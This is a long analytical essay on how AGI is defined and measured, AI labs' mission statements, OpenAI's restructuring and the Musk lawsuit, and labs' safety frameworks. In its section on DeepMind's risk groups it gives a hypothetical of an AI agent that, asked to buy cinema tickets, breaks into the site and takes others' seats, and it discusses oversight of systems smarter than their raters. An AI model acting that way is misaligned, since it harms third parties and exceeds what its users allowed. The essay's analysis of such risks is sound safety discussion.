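Language models did very badly on ARC for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize to run the test and a related competition, wrote this announcement in December 2024, after OpenAI let him test a preview of o3, its new reasoning model.

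On 100 unpublished tasks, o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. With 1,024 samples, it used about 172 times as much computing power and generated around 57 million tokens (fragments of words) per task, compared with 335,000 with six.

Estimates of the price changed after the announcement. On the day itself, Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that running the smaller setting on 400 public tasks cost $6,677, or about $17 a task, and that OpenAI had not disclosed the cost of the larger setting. ARC Prize later recalculated the cost for the unpublished tasks using newer prices and got $26 a task for the smaller setting and $4,560 for the larger. Paying a person to solve a task cost roughly $5.

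Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. He thought earlier language models worked by retrieving and applying stored routines, so they could not handle tasks that required a new combination of them. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of written reasoning until it found one that fitted the task. He argued that GPT-4 could not have achieved the same result with any amount of extra computing.

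There were reasons for caution. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public practice tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody knew how much it had helped. Years earlier, simple programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules had scored up to 50%. A combination of cheap entries to ARC Prize's competition could now score 81% on the private tasks, and nobody suggested that those entries were close to AGI. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 also differed from the one Chollet had tested.

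Chollet concluded that o3 was not AGI. Even at the larger setting, it failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that people find very easy. He was preparing ARC-AGI-2, which kept the format but had tasks that were harder for machines and still easy for people. Early results suggested that o3 might score below 30% on it even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95% with no training.

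He proposed a different test, under which AGI will exist when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This test doesn't need a list of tasks fixed in advance, so it avoids one of the worst problems with the common definition. But it works much better for ruling AGI out than for confirming it. A single easy puzzle that a system can't solve is enough to show that the system isn't AGI, while a failure to find such a puzzle may only mean that nobody has thought of one yet.

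*PotARCin* reports that systems have since come close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize has followed ARC-AGI-2 with a third test, ARC-AGI-3. *PotARCin* examines whether a system that produces the right grid has learned the rule well enough to apply it to closely related problems.

### The first claims of arrival

The first prominent claim that AGI was in sight came well before o3. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", about their experiments with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They tested it on new problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. In *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, Metz describes one puzzle, which was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable way. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs on the book in three rows with space between them.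 The answer's ingenuity startled the researchers, who had expected the problem to need an intuitive grasp of the physical world.

Bubeck and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI, as quoted in Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*. Their own introduction calls the approach subjective and informal, as a critic pointed out in Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*. A brilliant answer to one puzzle is good evidence that a model can give such answers, but little evidence of how often it does. Outside experts could not check the results, because the Microsoft team had used a version of GPT-4 from before OpenAI trained it to avoid hate speech and misinformation, and Microsoft said the public version was less powerful.

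Later in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, its former director of research, dropped the word "incomplete" in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that models such as ChatGPT were already general in five ways: they covered almost any topic, performed many kinds of task, worked with images and sound as well as text, used dozens of languages, and could take on a new task from instructions or a few examples.

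The last of these, which researchers call in-context learning, matters most to the argument. It lets a model attempt any task a user can describe, including tasks nobody thought of during training, whereas a narrow system can only do what its engineers planned for. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the models with ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945 that was slow and unreliable by later standards. People now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could run any kind of program. They thought the models' invented citations and arithmetic mistakes were similar faults, which later versions would reduce.

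The comparison holds if AGI means generality alone. It fails under the common definition, which also requires a system to perform at least as well as humans. Morris and colleagues make this objection in *Levels of AGI*, arguing that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, is not yet good enough at those tasks.

A model's score may also reflect memory if its training data included the test's questions, or very similar ones, a problem known as contamination. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged much of this. They wrote that a person who passes a law exam can usually do much that the exam didn't cover, whereas developers may have tuned a model to that exact type of question. The models of 2023 could pass the qualifying exams for law and medicine without being fit to practise either. To limit contamination, Burnell and colleagues now recommend that testers keep their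 questions private.

The claim about learning had the weakest support. These models were supposed to be good at learning a new task from a few examples, but GPT-4 scored close to zero on ARC, which tests only that. A defender could fairly reply that coloured grids suit human eyes better than a model trained mostly on text, and that GPT-4 could learn many tasks from examples in words. But the ability would then be narrower than "anything that can be described".

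Gary Marcus (2023) replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. He placed the claim in a long line of premature ones going back to the 1960s, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky apparently thought a summer would be enough to solve computer vision.

Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found the same tendency among language models. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests, compared with 40 to 60% in typical studies of people. In that sense the models have general intelligence. But developers build each model to beat earlier ones at everything and train them on overlapping text, which would produce much the same pattern. A group of uniformly mediocre models could show it too.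 Krakauer also cites a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, who found little evidence that the models could handle unfamiliar problems and preferred to call what they had "artificial general achievement".

Four academics at the University of California San Diego later argued in a comment in *Nature* that human-level AGI had already arrived, as Johnson reported for the university.

### Levels of AGI

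Morris and colleagues wanted to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale, like the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. After reviewing nine earlier definitions and near-definitions, including the Turing test and OpenAI's Charter, they settled on six principles:

1. **Capabilities, not processes.** An AGI doesn't have to think as people do or be conscious.
2. **Generality and performance.** How many tasks a system can do and how well it does them both matter, and testers should assess them separately.
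3. **Cognitive and metacognitive tasks.** Physical skills are optional. Metacognitive skills, such as learning something new or knowing when to ask for help, are essential.
4. **Potential, not deployment.** A system that could do a job counts, even if the law or customers' distrust keeps it out of work.
5. **Ecological validity.** Tests should resemble things that people value in real life, including artistic and social tasks that are hard to score automatically.
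6. **The path, not a single endpoint.** Each level should have its own tests and its own known risks.

The first principle separates Morris and colleagues from Chollet, who considers how much knowledge and practice went into a skill. They disregard where a skill came from, though they include learning among the abilities a system must have.

Their table has two columns, one for narrow systems and one for general systems. The examples date from September 2023.

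| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing the work through an online marketplace |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
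| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging AGI overall. Krakauer misreads the paper as giving them no level of AGI. The paper also lists the same models as Competent narrow AI, but only for a few tasks.

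Rival definitions of AGI can fit at different levels of a scale like this. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were describing Emerging AGI. Most older definitions correspond to Competent AGI, and Morris and colleagues think the labour-replacing systems in OpenAI's Charter are closer to Virtuoso. On this view, people who disagreed about whether AGI existed in 2023 may have agreed about what the chatbots could do but differed over which level counts as AGI.

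The percentiles are hard to apply. Emerging compares a system with unskilled people, while every higher level compares it with skilled people, which leaves a wide gap between Emerging and Competent. A translation program at the 30th percentile of professional translators is far better than an unskilled person but not yet Competent. Morris and colleagues also depart from their own rule when they rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. The rule calls for a comparison with people who can draw.

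### Grading one system

Morris and colleagues don't supply the list of tasks. They hoped a wide range of institutions would develop a test and keep adding to it, because nobody can list everything a general system might do. In the main text, they describe the required share as "most" tasks or "the majority" of a test, and they mention only in a footnote that they expect it to be very high.

A hypothetical system takes a test of 100 tasks and does better than an unskilled person on all of them. It scores at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on 55 tasks, between the 50th and the 90th on 30, and below the 50th on the other 15, all of which involve learning a new skill. Its level depends on what share of the tasks a level requires, and on whether the testers leave out learning tasks or add 40 more, on which it also does poorly.

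| Task list | More than half required | 80% required | 90% required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 tasks | Expert | Competent | Emerging |
| 40 learning tasks added | Competent | Emerging | Emerging |
| All learning tasks removed | Expert | Competent | Competent |

With the original list, the system reaches the 90th percentile on 55% of tasks and the 50th on 85%. After the additions, the shares are 39% and 61%, and without any learning tasks they are 65% and 100%. A developer could truthfully call the system an Expert AGI while a critic called it Emerging, the level of the chatbots of 2023. The principles exclude the last row, which has no learning tasks, because they make learning essential. But they don't specify whether a system must pass every learning task or can make up for failures with strength elsewhere. If it must pass them all, this system stays at Emerging however well it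 does on other tasks.

Aguilera Briones raises a related concern about who controls the scale. Morris and colleagues published their framework openly, but they set out no procedure for choosing or revising the tests, and those choices remain linked to a laboratory whose own systems the scale would grade. Another weakness is that the scale draws a single line between narrow and general systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel meant to correct this with the five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Burnell and colleagues' 2026 framework, also from Google DeepMind, builds on Morris and colleagues' levels by comparing systems with people one mental ability at a time.

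### A separate scale for autonomy

Morris and colleagues use a second scale for how much a system does without human direction. For each step, they give the level of ability that they think would probably make it workable.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Ability that would probably suffice | Example of a new risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | None | None |
| 1: Tool | The human controls the task and hands over routine parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of human skills |
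| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust, manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI share the work as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Emotional attachment to the AI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads and the human guides it or helps | Expert AGI | Mass loss of jobs |
| 5: Agent | The AI works independently | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentrated power |

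The highest level of autonomy that a system can handle is not always the best one to use. Someone taking a driving test needs to do the driving, even if the car could drive itself perfectly. Similarly, a laboratory could build a Virtuoso AGI and use it only as a consultant.

Rating capability separately from autonomy is therefore useful for safety. OpenAI's Charter counts only "highly autonomous" systems as AGI, so a developer could avoid the label by keeping a person in charge. *Levels of AGI* would give the system the same capability rating either way and treat the reduced autonomy as a separate safety decision. A developer could still make the opposite mistake and give an Emerging system the independence that Morris and colleagues would reserve for a Virtuoso.

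### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a scale of its own, which Bloomberg then reported. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, lists the stages:

1. Chatbots that hold conversations.
2. "Reasoners" that solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools.
3. Agents that take actions.
4. Systems that help with invention.
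5. Systems that do the work of an entire organisation.

OpenAI told its staff that it was at the first stage and close to the second. Each higher level on the DeepMind scale means doing the same broad range of tasks better, whereas each of OpenAI's stages brings a different kind of activity. Acting independently is itself one of those stages, so ability and autonomy rise together. The stages are easy to picture and probably describe a company's product plans quite well. They are less convincing as a measure of progress towards general ability, because a system doesn't have to pass through them in order. AlphaFold had already helped scientists make discoveries, which is close to the fourth stage, although it couldn't hold a conversation or act as an agent.

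OpenAI's list of five stages doesn't mention AGI. Goldman asked whether it would arrive at the fourth stage, the fifth, or a sixth that OpenAI hadn't mentioned. The answer mattered commercially in 2024 because Microsoft's rights still depended on when OpenAI's board declared AGI, and none of the five stages required the board to declare it.

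## 2021 to 2026: what the laboratories' mission statements say, and what "safely" commits them to

A mission statement describes what a laboratory intends to do with an AI system and for whom, whereas DeepMind's levels and OpenAI's stages describe what the system can do. Most mission statements are a single sentence, so a small change of wording can matter. For example, a company that promises to ensure a good outcome could succeed without building the system itself, by helping a rival or persuading everyone to wait, but a company that promises to build it could not.

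### Eight missions compared

Companies reword these sentences often, so the table gives a year for each wording.

| Laboratory | What it wants to build | Verb | Word for safety | Who benefits | What enforces the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | AGI | Ensure | None | All of humanity | A foundation that appoints the directors; undertakings to two attorneys general |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI | Build | "Responsibly" | Humanity | Internal review councils |
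| Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing named; the aim is a transition through "transformative AI" | Ensure | "Safely" | The world | Public benefit corporation; a trust that can elect most directors |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Superintelligence | Build | "Safe" | Nobody named | Ordinary company law |
| Meta, 2025 | "Personal superintelligence" | Bring | None | Everyone | Ordinary company law |
| Microsoft AI, 2025 | "Humanist superintelligence" | Work towards | "Within limits" | People and humanity | Ordinary company law |
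| xAI, 2023 | Nothing named; the aim is to understand the universe | Understand | None | Nobody named | Ordinary company law since 2024 |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | AGI | Unravel | None | Nobody named | Ordinary company law |

Half of these statements don't mention safety, but that is weak evidence of how seriously the companies take it. A company can discuss safety elsewhere, as Mark Zuckerberg does in his 2025 letter on personal superintelligence, where he raises safety concerns a few paragraphs after stating Meta's aim. A company can also put "safe" in a slogan without any effort.

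When a mission statement includes a safety word, the word can apply to different things. Google DeepMind's "responsibly" describes how the company behaves. Safe Superintelligence's "safe" describes the product, so the company would fail its mission if it built a dangerous machine, however careful it had been. Anthropic's "safely" describes how the world gets through a period of change. This is the most ambitious use and the hardest to hold a company to, because someone else could cause a bad outcome.

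OpenAI's website also defines AGI in two ways. The *About* page explains the AGI in its mission as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is looser than the Charter's definition. The mission therefore covers different systems depending on which definition a reader uses.

The last column has the least substance. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, but the directors decide how much weight to give it. Anthropic also has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and had given up that status by May 2024, a few months after its owner, Elon Musk, first sued OpenAI for abandoning its non-profit mission.

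### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. People who worried about a race had, on the face of it, added another runner. Anthropic published its justification in March 2023 under the title "Core Views on AI Safety". In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI may become extremely powerful within about a decade, because more computing power has so far brought fairly predictable gains.
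2. Nobody yet knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably.
3. Some safety problems, and some of the remedies, appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need to work on those models.
4. Such models are expensive, so the research needs a company that can pay for them.

OpenAI's founders had argued mainly that they would be more careful than whoever else might build AGI first. The third step here instead gives a scientific reason for being at the frontier. For example, researchers may want to use one model to find flaws in another's answers, and they cannot test that method on models too weak to spot a flaw.

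This is a good reason to have access to frontier models, but a weaker reason to lead the field. A laboratory six months behind the leader would still have models as good as the best in the world six months earlier. Outsiders can also contribute without training such models. Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) credits two research non-profits, Apollo and Redwood, with advice on the misalignment section of the company's safety policy.

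Anthropic acknowledged that its work might speed up the race. It had trained a first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but kept it for research. Anthropic probably gave something up by not releasing the model, so the decision is better evidence of caution than a mission statement. But Anthropic later became one of OpenAI's main competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a newcomer close behind the leader makes disaster more likely even if the newcomer loses.

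Anthropic answers that a careful competitor can raise everyone's standards. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. But the British government was asking companies for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence.

### Safe Superintelligence's single product

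Ilya Sutskever, who had argued at OpenAI for an "overwhelming hardware advantage", left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and said they would sell nothing until they had built it.

The founders reasoned that product launches and sales targets distract researchers and create pressure to release things early, and that a company without customers could keep its safety work ahead of its capabilities. They still intended to advance capabilities as fast as possible, provided safety stayed ahead. Their announcement gave no measure of either, so only the company can judge whether it is keeping the promise.

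The founders promised to shield the work only from *short-term* commercial pressure, and their plan leaves other pressures in place. Investors who put in billions of dollars will eventually want a return, and a rival's progress could hurry the company as much as a customer could.

There is also a safety argument for selling earlier products. When millions of people use a weak system, they find faults that its developers missed, while those faults can do only limited damage. If a company releases nothing until it has a superintelligence, it gives up this testing, and society has to adapt in one step. Sutskever moved towards this view. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said there was a lot of value in letting people see powerful AI, and that the plan to go straight to superintelligence might change.

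### "Safely" in OpenAI's tax forms

American charities describe their mission each year on Form 990, a public tax form. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared all nine of OpenAI's forms. Gioino's list contains six wordings, so OpenAI changed the statement five times rather than six.

| Tax year | Stated aim | Words about safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
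|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity, and share plans openly | Help the world build "safe AI technology" | Included |
| 2018–2019 | The same, without the sentence on sharing plans | The same | Included |
| 2020 | The same, slightly reworded | The same | Included |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | Develop and "responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Included |
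| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | "Safely", as well as the 2021 wording | Included |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | None | Removed |

Every form before 2024 mentioned "safe" technology, but only those for 2022 and 2023 used the word "safely". Gioino writes incorrectly that all of them used it.

The 2024 wording also had a precedent in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which stated the mission without "safely" but promised in the next sentence to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". The 2024 form kept the mission statement and left out that promise.

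Altman signed the form, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, on 17 November 2025, three weeks after OpenAI completed its restructuring. Other parts of the form still mention safety. The account of the year's work uses the old phrase when it mentions the importance of building AI that "safely benefits humanity", and it records that OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024.

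Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies the accountability of non-profits at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had removed safety from its mission statement. He argues in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* that the change shows OpenAI putting profit ahead of the safety of its products. If the mission doesn't mention safety, it will be hard to hold a board responsible for neglecting it. Ebrahim blames OpenAI's board for apparently abandoning a mission of safety, and the two attorneys general for letting it happen.

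Gioino quotes OpenAI as replying that it had rephrased its mission and planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". OpenAI added that the words had changed "to serve the same goal", which was to benefit humanity. It had used the same phrase about attempting to build safe AGI in 2019, when it announced its for-profit arm. The reply therefore explains an older change of wording but not why "safely" disappeared from the tax form six years later.

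An explicit mention of safety is harder to argue away than an implied one, though OpenAI can fairly say that the new sentence implies safety, since an AGI that caused a catastrophe would not benefit humanity. The deletion of the statement that a need for financial return did not constrain OpenAI may matter more. OpenAI had told the tax authorities this in its forms for 2016 to 2023, and it removed the statement just after making itself more attractive to investors.

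### What the restructuring requires

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation then held 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%.

The non-profit foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, however few shares it holds. It gave up a claim on most of the profits. Ebrahim confuses ownership with control in inferring from its 26% stake that it gave up nearly three-quarters of its control.

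OpenAI made a series of undertakings so that the states would not oppose the change. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these bear most directly on safety:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, and the company needs its approval for actions relating to safety and security.
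- The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company.
- The company may not change its stated mission without the foundation's written approval, and the attorney general must have 21 days' notice before the foundation gives it.
- The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

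Delaware, where both organisations are incorporated, obtained similar terms. Mondaq summarises one as putting public safety and security above shareholders' interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) includes a condition that the foundation must have, within a year, at least two directors who are not on the company's board.

The first California undertaking is much stronger than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation, which only requires directors to weigh the public purpose against profit. But it refers directors to a mission that doesn't mention safety. If the committee wanted three more months of tests on a model that would earn $5 billion in that time, the directors could not count the $5 billion as a gain for shareholders. A director could still argue that the money would pay for research that benefits humanity,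 or that a less careful rival would use the three months to get ahead. Both arguments are about the mission, so the rule would allow the directors to consider them as reasons to release the model sooner.

Much therefore depends on who sits on the committee and what they know. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain, which quotes this testimony, calls it encouraging but notes that OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee used its powers.

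The same group found several weaknesses in September 2026. The committee's members all worked part-time, and there was no public evidence that they had their own staff. Kolter was still the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, so the other directors were, in effect, supervising themselves. The deadline for a second such director was less than two months away. OpenAI had not published the contract that defines "safety and security", so outsiders couldn't tell which decisions needed the committee's approval.

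In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), these critics called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal. Unlike a mission statement, the memorandum allows California to bring a dispute before a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent.

### What Musk v. OpenAI decided

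Musk, as a private donor, tried to enforce OpenAI's mission. He claimed that his early donations had created a charitable trust, a legal arrangement that obliges the recipient to use the money for a particular charitable purpose. If so, OpenAI's shift toward seeking profit might have breached the trust.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers never decided whether the trust existed. When she refused to block the restructuring in March 2025, she wrote that the question "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Musk's emails with the other founders suggested that the trust existed, but other evidence indicated that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself.

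In January 2026 the judge sent the claim to trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) describes two parts of the ruling that matter to other donors. OpenAI had argued that Musk could not sue because he gave his $38 million through an intermediary. The judge rejected this argument because accepting it would leave many charitable trusts with no one to enforce them. She also cited a private note from November 2017, when the founders were discussing OpenAI's legal structure. In it, Greg Brockman wrote that if OpenAI promised to remain a non-profit and became a "b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie".

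The trial ended on 18 May 2026. After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he had missed a three-year limit. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the time limit was the first question on the verdict form, and that jurors had to skip the remaining questions if the claim was late. They therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

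Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory jury's verdict in an order of 20 May, which is the latest ruling on the mission. Musk asked her for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal at once, but according to Mondaq, by mid-August she had not granted one and he had not filed an appeal. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), published on 26 November, still describes the appeal as something Musk said he would do. The rest of the California case concerns competition between companies, which has little to do with OpenAI's founding purpose.

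The case therefore left open whether a mission binds a laboratory, but it showed that donors have only a limited opportunity to enforce one. OpenAI moved away from its original structure in stages between 2019 and 2025, and a donor who waits to see where such a change is heading may be too late to object.

A victory for Musk would not have settled what "safely" requires either. He claimed he had given OpenAI money on the condition that it share its technology as open source and remain a non-profit. But a non-profit can build a dangerous system, and Sutskever had warned in 2016 that sharing everything might help someone else build one.

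### Four ways an AGI could cause harm

A laboratory's technical policies are a better guide to what it means by safety than its mission statement. In April 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sorts the risks into four groups. In their summary of the paper, Dragan and colleagues define AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. They illustrate one of the groups, misalignment, with a system that a user asks to buy cinema tickets. The same request can illustrate the other three groups.

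| Risk | What goes wrong | With the cinema tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person deliberately uses the system to do harm | A tout tells the system to break into the cinema's website |
| Misalignment | The system pursues something its developers and users did not intend | Asked only to buy tickets, it breaks in and takes seats that other people have booked |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | It trusts an out-of-date listing and buys tickets for the wrong night |
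| Structural risks | Many people and systems interact badly, with no single one at fault | Millions of assistants buy at the same moment, and nobody can get a seat without one |

Dragan and colleagues call the third group "accidents". The distinction matters because each group needs a different remedy. To prevent misuse, a developer can restrict access to dangerous abilities and stop thieves from copying the model. These measures do nothing about misalignment, where the harm comes from the system rather than the user. Making a system more obedient reduces misalignment but also makes the system more useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

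Misalignment also gets harder to detect as systems improve. Developers train a model partly by rating its answers, which becomes difficult when the model is better at the task than the people rating it. Dragan and colleagues give an example from Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose one time in 10,000. Experts did not at first see how good the move was, so an expert grading AlphaGo might have marked it as an error.

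DeepMind's proposed remedy, amplified oversight, uses AI systems to help people judge other AI systems. For instance, two models might argue opposite sides of a question so that each exposes the other's errors. This works only if a good argument is easier to recognise than to produce, and if the models don't both miss the same errors. DeepMind presents the approach as a research plan with many open problems.

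The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, on the grounds that ordinary engineering practices, such as testing and gradual release, already reduce mistakes, and that one company can do little about structural risks by itself. This is reasonable, but the race between laboratories is a structural risk, and careful work by each developer would not remove it.

### How a measurement becomes a decision

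The main documents that turn "safely" into instructions are safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties safeguards to measured levels of dangerous capability. Most work in much the same way:

1. The developer describes a severe harm, such as a biological attack, and how a model might contribute to it.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that contribution becomes serious.
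3. It tests each new model, usually leaving a margin in case the tests understate what the model can do.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, or might have, the developer adds the safeguards assigned to that level.
5. Somebody decides whether the safeguards are good enough for the developer to continue training or release the model.

For the last step, some developers write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. In the simplest kind, the developer argues that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Once a model passes the threshold, that argument fails, and the developer has to show instead that its safeguards will prevent the harm.

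Anthropic followed this process in its May 2025 decision about Claude Opus 4. The harm was a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the threshold was a model that could significantly help people with only basic technical training make or obtain one. In one of several tests, volunteers spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%.

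Each score had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Within those margins, the two scores could be as close as 38% and 50%, which would mean the model helped by a factor of 1.3, or as far apart as 12% and 76%, a factor of more than 6. A written plan is also much easier to produce than a weapon. The test therefore could not show whether Opus 4 was above or below the threshold.

Anthropic announced that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, though it did not claim the model had. As a precaution, it released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards, which included filters that block detailed help with such weapons and extra security against theft of the model. The safety case was now based on what users could get out of the model rather than what the model could do, so it depended on how well the filters worked.

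This is probably the best argument for safety frameworks. Because Anthropic had chosen the threshold and the safeguards in advance, its staff didn't have to devise them from scratch with a finished product and commercial pressure to release it. The company also had to publish reasons that outsiders could criticise. But it still chose the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests and judged the results.

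A framework helps much less when it doesn't specify safeguards for the level a model has reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, has a "critical" level above "high", and OpenAI had promised to work out the safeguards for it before any model reached it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It paused some of its work on Astra, and in August it said it would update the framework. In September, the group Not For Private Gain found that the framework still specified no safeguards for the critical level and that, in its view, OpenAI was improvising the restrictions it applied.

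A framework has legal force only if the law covers it. Under SB 53, a California AI safety law, OpenAI faces penalties if it breaks its Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to comply with that law and European rules. Not For Private Gain describes this framework as a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
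|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical level | OpenAI stops further development until it has safeguards | No equivalent commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may" seek their input |
| Who judges thresholds and safeguards | A named internal group, the Safety Advisory Group | Not assigned to that group |
| Models that only staff use | Covered | Mostly not covered |

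The comparison shows fairly precisely what "safely" commits OpenAI to by law, which is less than OpenAI has said it will do. OpenAI may still keep all the stricter promises, and a company has an obvious reason to put only what it is sure of into a legally enforceable document.

### Anthropic gives up the promise to pause alone

Anthropic made the strongest promise in any of the early frameworks. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what other companies did. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that drops this commitment.

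The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would still delay development if it had a significant lead and saw a serious risk of catastrophe, but it no longer promises to stop while competitors continue. Instead, it promises to publish its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Competitors were advancing quickly, and governments had not introduced the rules it had hoped its example would encourage. Tests like the one on Opus 4 often gave unclear results, which made a clear threshold hard to apply. Its main argument was that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone.

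Chris Painter of METR, who read a draft, found the change understandable but worrying. He saw it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He also feared that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm. Another objection is that a promise to stop matters mainly when stopping is difficult, and Anthropic withdrew its promise just as fiercer competition was making it more difficult to stop.

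Armstrong and colleagues' model supports Anthropic's main argument in some cases and undermines it in others. If the most careful laboratory is leading and stops, a less careful one wins. If it is second, stopping alone can help a great deal. Suppose three laboratories have capabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. The leader is only 0.1 ahead, so it can choose a safety level of only 0.2. If the second laboratory drops out, the lead grows to 0.5 and the leader can choose total safety. But if the third laboratory had a capability of 0.69, the leader's safety level would rise only to 0.22, because another rival would be close behind.

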